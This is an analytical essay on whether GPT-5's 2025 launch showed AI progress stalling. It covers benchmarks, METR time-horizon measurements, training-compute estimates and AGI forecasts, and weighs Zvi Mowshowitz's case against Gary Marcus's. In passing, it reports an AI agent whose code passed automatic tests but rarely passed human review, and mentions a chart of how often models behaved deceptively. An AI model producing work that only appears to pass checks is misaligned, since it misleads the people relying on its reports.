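# Did GPT-5 show that AI progress had hit a wall? Zvi Mowshowitz's rebuttal and the evidence since

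## The launch of GPT-5 and the claim that AI had stalled

GPT-5 is a family of large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. Users complained almost at once, and within two weeks commentators were asking whether AI progress had stalled. The question mattered because companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the expectation that AI would become much stronger. Some of their leaders were predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human expert can, would arrive within a few years. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) answered in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* that OpenAI had botched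 the launch of a good set of models and that progress was still very fast.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and picks up grammar, facts and some problem-solving skill. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves. "Scaling" means improving models by using more data and computation, usually in pretraining and with a larger model.

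Confidence in scaling goes back to a report that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. The computer scientist Cal Newport explains in his *New Yorker* article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that many experts had expected big models to start memorising their training text, but Kaplan's team found that they kept improving along a power law. Newport likens the curve to a hockey stick, which is misleading. The law describes a falling prediction error. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same fraction, so each further cut of that size takes ten times as much computation as the one before. The law was also only an observed regularity, and Kaplan's team wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of it.

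GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (March 2023) were large and obvious improvements. Newport, citing reporting by The Information, writes that by the spring of 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was promising employees another such jump from a model code-named Orion. By the autumn, the results had disappointed. OpenAI and its rivals put more of their effort into post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. OpenAI released its first, o1, in late 2024 and the much stronger o3 in the spring of 2025. It had also released GPT-4o before o1, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 after it, so regular ChatGPT users had seen much of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 before GPT-5 came out.

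### One name for several models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a "unified system" with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the conversation's type and difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card* matched each new model to an older one. The table lists those pairs alongside Mowshowitz's judgements in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, which he reached after using the models for most of a week.

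| Option in ChatGPT | How it answers | Predecessor | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | At once | GPT-4o | Not much better, apart from personality and less flattery |
| Thinking | After reasoning | o3 | Substantial upgrade |
| Pro | After longer reasoning, with parallel attempts | o3-Pro | Substantial upgrade |
| Auto | The router decides | None; users chose by hand | Poor, except on the free tier |

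A person's opinion of "GPT-5" therefore depended heavily on which model had replied. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) noted that the fast model was much less of a leap than the reasoning one, and most people saw the fast one. According to figures from Altman that Mowshowitz quotes, the share of free users using a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% before the launch to 7% after it. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, it rose from 7% to 24%. Despite this sharp rise, a large majority of users were still judging GPT-5 by its weaker model.

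### The rollout and the promises

The router broke on the first day. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Altman said that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of the day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Plus subscribers could choose the reasoning model by hand, but at first they could send it only 200 messages a week. OpenAI doubled the limit and then raised it to 3,000.

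During the launch livestream, a chart of how often the models behaved deceptively showed a wrong figure for GPT-5. A demonstration of how wings produce lift repeated a common textbook error, and a sample game let the player keep jumping in mid-air indefinitely. VentureBeat reported that Altman blamed the chart errors on tired people working late and said the written documents had the right numbers.

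The removal of the older models caused the most anger. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, o3 and several others in ChatGPT, and Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some people had come to rely on them as friends, therapists or romantic partners. More than 4,000 users signed a petition for GPT-4o's return, according to Newport's summary of his article *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*. The day after the launch, Altman agreed to let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o, and a menu of models soon reappeared. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he told reporters the following week (Fortune, 2025).

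Very little of this bears on the state of AI research. The faulty switch and missing personality were product management failures, and people who wanted GPT-4o back mostly wanted its warmth. But one complaint did concern capability. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump and that the step to GPT-5 was "not noticeably better".

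Altman had invited the comparison. Windows Central reported that before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars* and, on a podcast, likened the work to the Manhattan Project. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject. He told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, that scaling laws "absolutely" still held. However, *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a press briefing in which Altman said that GPT-5 fell short of AGI, partly because it could not learn continuously. The article also cites a warning from The Information that the gain would be smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The general public had mostly heard Altman's grander comparisons, though anyone who followed the trade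 press had reason to expect an incremental model.

### The case that progress had stalled

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had been making the argument longest. In a 2022 essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he wrote that scaling laws were extrapolations from past trends and might not last. In *GPT-5*, a newsletter post written in the days after the launch, he granted that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and had got several of his own test questions right. He objected to the kinds of mistakes it still made, such as losing track of the rules of chess, mislabelling the parts of objects in pictures, inventing facts and sometimes miscounting.

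Marcus traces these failures to one cause, distribution shift. Neural networks perform well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on cases that do not. In 1998 he reported that the networks of the time could not extend a general rule beyond the range of their examples. If that weakness is inherent, more data will widen the range of cases a model handles well, but the model will still fail outside that range. This would explain why rival companies' models have the same faults as OpenAI's, which bad luck or bad management at one firm would not. As new evidence, he cited a study from Arizona State University that called step-by-step reasoning in language models "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. He overstated the result by presenting it as true of the latest and most capable models, since the Arizona State team had trained small models from scratch on artificial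 tasks. How far their finding applies to a system like GPT-5 is an open question.

Marcus (2025) took the case to a wider public in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, an essay published in *The New York Times* on 3 September. The essay added two examples from other companies. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was in Marcus's view only moderately better, and Meta's very large Llama 4 was mostly seen as a failure. Marcus wanted money to go instead to systems with explicit internal models of the world, to building in basic concepts such as time and causality, and to "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with the rules and logic of older AI programs. The essay said that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". That follows only if GPT-5 was a large scale-up, which Mowshowitz denies.

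The word "wall" caused much of the confusion that followed. Most readers will take it to mean that AI has stopped improving, but Marcus defines it in the August post as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". On that definition, a model can break records in mathematics and programming and still have hit a wall if it keeps failing in the old ways on unfamiliar problems. Mowshowitz invites readers to compare GPT-5 with what was available in 2022 and then say whether AI hit a wall. That comparison refutes the popular meaning but barely addresses Marcus's. Marcus's definition is also weak, because there will always be some failure to point to unless someone names the stuck dimensions, and a test for each, in advance. Marcus mentions that OpenAI had already fixed the counting of the letter "r" in "blueberries". He can reply that this fixed one instance and not the type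 of error, but a handful of instances cannot prove or disprove a claim about types of error.

Newport argues that when bigger models stopped paying off, engineers turned from pretraining to post-training. He compares pretraining to building a car, with GPT-3 as a sedan and GPT-4 as a sports car, and post-training to souping it up. "No amount of tweaking" will turn a Camry into a Ferrari, he writes. As evidence, he notes that gains were concentrated in areas such as programming. He also cites "The Illusion of Thinking", a paper by Apple researchers in which reasoning models' performance on puzzles fell to zero once the puzzles passed a modest level of complexity.

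The metaphor rests on an unproven assumption that post-training can only bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining. By August 2025 there was already evidence against a strict version of this. In July, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians, which was far beyond what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI's entry was a general reasoning model. There is better support for Newport's narrower observation that post-training had helped most with tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that a person who used ChatGPT for party invitations might see no improvement.

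The *Financial Times* article *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) said that AI companies faced physical and economic limits because they had used up the free text on the internet, and computing power was scarce and needed a lot of energy. It quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, who saw diminishing returns from models that learn only from text but no ceiling for systems that learn from video and other sources. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, compared the mood to the 1980s, when an earlier AI boom collapsed because its products made too little money. His warning was about investors, who can abandon a technology that is still improving. Altman said that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better", while the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, took this to mean that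 casual conversation leaves little room for improvement while coding and research leave plenty, which seems the natural reading.

### Miscounted letters and altered riddles

Marcus wrote in *The New York Times* that GPT-5 had got some easy maths questions wrong, that it "couldn’t count reliably" and that it sometimes gave absurd replies to old riddles. Mowshowitz called the counting claim "especially misleading" and the riddle claim "highly misleading". The counting claim, he says, rested on a single adversarial example, a question that somebody had designed or searched for because the model gets it wrong. GPT-5 answers real old riddles easily, but stumbles on altered versions that resemble a famous riddle and have a different answer.

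A familiar riddle shows how the trick works. A boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate, he is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone changes the riddle to say outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model trained on thousands of copies of the original may still answer that the surgeon is the mother.

Mowshowitz wants critics who report an error to say whether they were trying to make the model fail or succeed, whether the question was typical, and whether the failure came on the first attempt or after a search. He also notes that "can't do it" might mean that the model never succeeds, never succeeds without special help, doesn't succeed reliably, or isn't perfect. Nearly any system can fail at nearly any task, but a newspaper reader who sees "couldn't count reliably" will imagine something much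 worse. Two academics he quotes agreed. The mathematician Daniel Litt accepted that GPT-5 can give poor answers to basic questions, but thought the passage was likely to mislead people about its mathematical ability. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, said it simply wasn't true that the models couldn't do maths or count.

Mowshowitz's description of what GPT-5 was like to use is the more accurate one. But he goes too far when he asks of the altered riddles, "Why should we care?" They fairly test the question Marcus cares about, which is whether a model works from the words in front of it or from its memory of similar words. A wrong answer to an altered riddle is evidence that the model relied on memory that time. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because nobody picked the riddles at random from the questions people ask.

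With web search on, and on prompts typical of ChatGPT's traffic, OpenAI found that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. The reasoning version's responses were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. o3 confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time. GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, which is still a lot for a mistake that no attentive person would make. These are a company's figures for its own product, but they point to a real improvement in reliability, and Marcus also conceded that hallucinations had become rarer.

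Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a ten-step job without a mistake about 90% of the time, and a hundred-step job about 37%. The odd errors that circulated in August 2025 were therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5 could count, but somewhat better evidence about how much it could be left to do unchecked, particularly since they came in places where a human supervisor would not think to look.

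### Mowshowitz and his replies

Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, publishes long, opinionated surveys of AI news. He believes that AI much smarter than people could end in human extinction and has said he would be glad to see progress towards it slow down, so he was not defending GPT-5 out of enthusiasm for the industry. He first responded with a series of posts in the week after the launch. An early instalment, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, called GPT-5 a "good (but not great) set of models", and the final one conceded that very fast routes to AGI had become less likely. He published the post subtitled "The Reverse DeepSeek Moment" the following week. In January 2025 a cheap, well-timed model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had led many people to overrate it, and Mowshowitz argued that price, timing and first impressions were now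 having the opposite effect, leading Washington to underrate OpenAI. The September post answered Marcus's essay point by point and also challenged White House officials who were treating near-term AGI as disproved.

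## Was GPT-5 below the trend? Benchmarks, release cadence and training compute

Mowshowitz claims that GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement on o3, a very large improvement on the original GPT-4, and "very much on trend". The first two claims are fairly easy to check, and the evidence supports them. Checking the third requires a trend to compare GPT-5 with, and few tests have stayed informative all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

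### Two generations compared

To compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, Mowshowitz drew on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that were widely cited in the field at the time and on which the older model did poorly. It found dramatic improvements in both periods. The method partly guaranteed this result, because a test that the older model mostly fails leaves plenty of room for improvement, so any period with real progress will show big gains. Epoch itself calls the approach naive.

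Using the same test throughout causes the opposite problem. *New Scientist* reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When the newsletter Obsolete asked which ones, the reporter named MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz, and HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replies that a model near full marks has no room for another large gain. The table gives the scores on these two tests and some others that Obsolete collected.

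| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | – | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| Composite of leading benchmarks, out of 100 | – | 25 | 69 |
| 50% time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Whether GPT-5 improved more than GPT-4 on HumanEval depends on the measure. GPT-4 gained 67 percentage points and GPT-5 only 26. But GPT-4 cut the share of failed exercises threefold, from 100% to 33%, while GPT-5 cut it about fivefold, from 33% to under 7%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had much more room to improve, and the gain there was very large.

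The last row is the most useful because a time horizon has no maximum score. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. By Epoch's figures, it rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete, using nearly the same numbers, concedes a relative slowdown. That concedes too much, because the second gap was also shorter, at 29 months against about 33. The time horizon doubled about every 6.4 months over the first gap and every 6.2 months over the second.

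### The small step from o3

Against the models that people were actually using in the summer of 2025, GPT-5 looked far less impressive.

| Measure | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.6% | 88.9% | – |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 86% | – | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 9.9% | 6.5% | 16% |
| 50% time horizon | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 50 min |
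| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 147 (o3-pro) | 147 |

The index in the last row combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Epoch AI ranks GPT-5 first by a small margin among the 136 models it was tracking at the time of release. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench by OpenAI's own figure, barely above the 74.5% of Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released the same week. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote at the time that GPT-5's advance in research-level mathematics was in line with the trend and that its lead on a test of research skills was within the margin of error.

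ARC-AGI-2 is an awkward result for anyone defending GPT-5, which scored 9.9% while Grok 4, a month older, scored 16%. The test's designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for a model that relies on memory, which is close to what worries Marcus. Cost explains some of the gap. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* put GPT-5 at $0.73 a puzzle and Grok 4 at $2 to $4. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, o3 scored 6.5% at about $0.83 a puzzle, so OpenAI had improved on its own model for slightly less money. Still, 9.9% is a low score and counts against the idea that GPT-5 led everywhere, though Grok 4's result does not suggest that the field had stopped.

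### Many small releases

Mowshowitz argues that the large total gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 felt small because notable models came out more often. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI released only one notable model, GPT-3.5, and had little competition. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each plausibly held the lead for a while.

Measured by time horizon, users gained less from moving to GPT-5 than from earlier upgrades. The time horizon rose fourfold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, from 9 seconds to 36, and roughly another eightfold with GPT-4. It rose about 1.5-fold from o3 to GPT-5. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists Claude 2 at 35% in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus at 47% in February 2024, o1-mini at 60% in September 2024 and Grok 4 at 87% in July 2025. GPT-5's score of 86% was therefore not a striking improvement on the models that came before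 it.

Epoch's Jaeho Lee later measured how long each model had stayed on top of the Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. When the lead changes this often, a company can hardly save up two years of improvements for one launch.

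Frequent releases explain why GPT-5 seemed like a small advance, but they would explain it equally well if progress had been slowing, because many small steps can add up to a lot or a little. Evidence that progress was fast has to come from the total improvement. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

Mowshowitz's "reverse DeepSeek moment" argument also gives reasons why people misjudged GPT-5 in particular. He says that in January 2025, talk of a "six million dollar model" made DeepSeek's r1 seem cheaper than it was, while in August people assumed that GPT-5 had cost far more than it had. DeepSeek had a clean app that displayed the model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI had usage caps and a broken router. r1's fresh style made it seem better than it was, while GPT-5's style annoyed people who missed GPT-4o, many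 of whom were judging the fast model. GPT-5's name also led people to expect a new generation, but it came just after Anthropic's release, and o1 and o3 had already delivered the most striking gains.

Most of these parallels describe the mood convincingly, but the one about the stock market is weaker. Mowshowitz thinks investors were badly confused in January, yet calls them smart for shrugging off GPT-5 in August, so their reaction is hard to use as evidence for either view.

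Mowshowitz's point about casual chat implies that people who asked only easy questions could hardly have noticed the improvement, however the launch had gone. He also cites Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, who said that progress looks faster to people who compare reasoning models with reasoning models, and faster still if they compare the most expensive versions.

### Measuring the trend with time horizons

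METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that took a person anywhere from about a second to around 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and recorded whether it succeeded.

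Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the team fitted a curve for each model. In its simplest form, the chance of completing a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. The curve through those two points implies that GPT-5 would complete about one in four eight-hour tasks, so a model can still succeed at tasks longer than its horizon. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and the model usually spends much less time working on them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the human times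 are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and that someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon doubled every 212 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 tests whether it kept up that pace. METR's *Evaluation reports* date from 16 April 2025 for o3 and 7 August for GPT-5, 113 days apart. The forum user tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's published horizons as 92 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. That is a 1.49-fold increase, or 0.57 of a doubling, which implies a doubling time of about 197 days.

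That is close to the long-run rate but considerably slower than the pace of 2025 as a whole. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, put that pace at 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt thought the fast 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when o3 came out, followed by ordinary progress. That would also explain why METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". o3 was already above the long-run line, so ordinary progress from there would leave GPT-5 above it too.

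But two data points are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 1 to 4.5 hours, and for its 80% horizon from 8 to 65 minutes. If o3's figure were exactly right, GPT-5's interval would allow anything from a decline to a doubling every 73 days. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy will raise every model's score together. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the whole trend more than any one model's horizon.

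In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with 228 tasks, including more than twice as many that take a person at least eight hours. The estimate for o3 rose to 121 minutes and the one for GPT-5 to 214. The same calculation with the new figures gives a doubling time of about 137 days, almost exactly the faster pace. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in how it had fitted the curves, and Epoch now lists GPT-5 at 203 minutes. Neither model had changed, so the August 2025 estimates were too imprecise to show whether progress had slowed since o3.

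The longer series is stronger evidence. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months, which fits poorly with a single jump at o3. It was fair, and perhaps cautious, to call GPT-5 "on trend" in August, if the trend means the seven-month doubling and not the much steeper curves some forecasters had drawn.

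### Higher scores and useful work

Even if all of this is true, it may matter less than it seems. Newport quotes Marcus as saying that he does not hear many companies call the 2025 models "a lot more useful to them" than those of 2024, even though the newer models score better. That is only an impression, but METR's own research supports the doubt.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Their tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed AI was speeding them up. METR also gave some of the same tasks to an AI agent, a model that works with tools over many steps. Its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. This is a serious problem for SWE-bench and the time horizon, which both rely on automatic scoring.

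Still, the trial tested early-2025 tools, which predate GPT-5. It measured their usefulness at one moment, while Marcus's claim is about change from one year to the next. Kwa and colleagues have some evidence on change. They scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. Each extra kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, but the models improved about as much on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. However, none of the tasks scored above 8, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the result doesn't cover the kind of work that matters most for AGI.

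Users' reports also support this, though they are limited evidence. Mowshowitz says that the original GPT-4 helped modestly with programming and that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 transformed it. Altman, who had a commercial interest in saying so, told journalists that business demand had doubled after the launch. Willison wrote in January 2026 that incremental improvements in the previous November's models had suddenly made it possible to tackle much harder coding problems. If usefulness comes in jumps like that, scores may rise for a year with little effect on office work before another small rise has a large effect. Newport and Marcus were right that benchmarks overstated what companies were getting from AI in mid-2025, but they had much less reason to think that its usefulness had stopped growing.

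### Did OpenAI scale GPT-5 up?

Marcus's conclusion that scaling had lost steam assumes that GPT-5 was a test of scaling. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model at OpenAI, as saying that pretraining compute grew about 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but not for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably took less computation than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February.

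Epoch's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of money than more pretraining. Developers used to spend around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and it cost far less because the starting amount was smaller. In Epoch's hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the newer methods, the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The real sums were probably larger, and Epoch acknowledges that its estimate of a tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

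OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it lacked the time, training data and computing power for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. OpenAI was also short of hardware. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 specialised chips (GPUs) at the start of 2025. Another hundredfold increase in training compute would have used around half of them for three months. Altman said OpenAI could have made "another giant model" but could not have served everyone who wanted to use it.

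Epoch's figures cover only the final training run, but OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, complained that Marcus never told readers of his essay that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Marcus called the complaint intellectually dishonest. He replied that GPT-5 was at least as big as GPT-4.5 and surely bigger than GPT-4, the model he had compared it with. Hashim answered that GPT-5 was not even a tenfold scale-up on GPT-4 and that a lot of evidence suggested it was smaller than GPT-4.5.

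Hashim is very probably right about GPT-4.5, and Marcus may be right about GPT-4. Greenblatt, who is no ally of Marcus, counts GPT-5 among the training runs "much bigger than GPT-4", though OpenAI has not published the figure. But the essay's argument requires a large increase in compute. Under a power law, a few times more compute yields only a modest improvement, and each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. GPT-5 therefore could not show "decisively" what happens when a company scales up, and readers of *The New York Times* should have been told this.

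GPT-4.5 would have been better evidence for Marcus's argument. It really was a large pretraining effort, Epoch suspects OpenAI originally meant it to be GPT-5, and most people found it disappointing. You believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which is decent evidence that size alone no longer guaranteed a lead.

Marcus's two examples from other companies support the same modest conclusion. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch says much the same of Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models. But both comparisons are with rivals, which may have had better methods, and measuring the effect of extra compute would require holding the methods fixed. Marcus does compare Grok 4 with an earlier xAI model, Grok 2, and finds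 it only moderately better, but ARC Prize's scores are hard to reconcile with that. Grok 3, the model in between, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, and Grok 4 then scored 16%, beating GPT-5. It is unclear how much of the gain came from pretraining, because xAI also spent heavily on reinforcement learning.

Marcus also replied that if OpenAI chose not to scale up, that was even more reason to think it knew the returns were diminishing. Greenblatt also takes the choice as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining compared with reinforcement learning, and Mowshowitz grants that making models bigger had "lost steam" in relative terms because of the cost. But a company will switch to a cheaper method even if the old one works as well as ever. Epoch expected the savings to be temporary because developers were increasing post-training compute so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months,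 that it would soon cost as much as pretraining. At that point, a larger model would be worth paying for again.

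## What one launch can show about AGI timelines

Some officials in Washington drew a much broader conclusion from GPT-5 than that pretraining had become a poor use of money. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on Twitter that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". He promised a fuller explanation, but when Mowshowitz replied in September, GPT-5 was the only reason Mowshowitz had seen for the claim.

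David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, had made a similar argument two days after the launch, declaring that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). The economist Tyler Cowen reposted the full statement with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks was attacking the idea of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, because the leading models had similar scores, their makers kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths.

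Sacks was more careful than Krishnan. He praised the "strong improvement" in the models and said the situation could change, so Mowshowitz was unfair to list him among those who say that models aren't improving. But Sacks's evidence, that AI companies kept overtaking one another in 2025, is mostly about take-off rather than timelines. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will become good enough to do AI research by itself, or to do most other expert work, and a take-off is what might follow. Until AI is that good, one would expect companies to keep overtaking one another whether or not a rapid take-off lay ahead. The overtaking in 2025 therefore showed that no take-off had begun, but very little about whether one would begin later.

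Mowshowitz worried about what officials would do if they believed AGI was far off. If it is decades away, advanced chips are much like any other export, and selling more of them helps American industry. If it might arrive within a few years, who owns the computing power matters much more, so he wanted to keep export controls on China. In August, he quoted a line in the *Financial Times* that Washington had turned to selling American chips and models now that AGI was "no longer considered a risk", but he admitted that the administration had chosen this course months earlier. GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for a policy they already had, so if the launch had any effect, it probably made that policy harder to reverse.

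### How soon is "imminent"?

Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's view was reasonable when applied to the next six months, or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI was preparing. But he thought it was plainly wrong when applied to the several years that a government has to plan for. He compared it to hearing in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war was growing, and concluding in 1911 that the danger had passed because there had been no war.

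The comparison is a little too convenient, since everyone knows that war broke out in 1914. Someone who had warned of a war that never came could have said the same thing in 1911. A quiet first year doesn't refute a warning about the next decade, but each quiet year that follows should make the warning somewhat less credible, and what matters is how much less.

GPT-5 was also just one company's product, and not its strongest model. A commentator who writes as Prinz pointed out that OpenAI could have given the name to o3 four months earlier, or waited about four months and given it to the unreleased model that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Either choice might have changed Krishnan's conclusion without changing what AI could do. Mowshowitz adds that one disappointing model from one lab would not have meant that major progress was years away. He is right, but the labs use similar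 methods, so a failure at OpenAI would have been some evidence about Google and Anthropic too.

Even Marcus did not think AGI was very far away. His essay called the chances of AGI by 2027 "remote" and gave no other date. On Twitter, Wildeford asked him about someone who thought AGI was 4 to 15 years away. Marcus replied that with 8 to 15 years "we might reach an agreement", but that four still seemed "awfully unlikely". Mowshowitz inferred a median of about 2036, which he called extremely soon for what could be the most important development in history. That median is Mowshowitz's own, since Marcus gave no probabilities, but the essay gave little hint that Marcus might accept a date as early as 2033. Marcus and Krishnan both denied that AGI was imminent, but a government that accepted Marcus's dates would still have little reason to ignore it.

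Mowshowitz misread "by 2027" as "before 2027 begins" and so accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the forum LessWrong, reported that three leading chatbots all interpreted it as by the end of 2027. The difference affects a calculation in Mowshowitz's post. He used chatbots' interpretation of "remote" as about a 2% chance over the next 16 months, which he said implied 8% to 25% over five years. If the monthly chance is constant, 2% over 16 months comes to about 7% over five years. If the 2% covers the 28 months to the end of 2027, the five-year figure falls to about 4%. Both figures may be too low, because the monthly chance would probably rise as AI improved. But these estimates are weak evidence in any case, since they rest on how chatbots interpreted one adjective.

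### The forecasts people gave in 2025

Mowshowitz all but ruled out full AGI in 2026 and would have bet heavily against 2027. If forced to choose a date, he would have said 2031, "loosely held", but he considered medians from 2028 to 2040 or later defensible. He thought it a large mistake to be almost certain either that AGI wouldn't come within five years or that it would come within fifteen. This is a sensible way to express uncertainty, but very few outcomes could prove it wrong.

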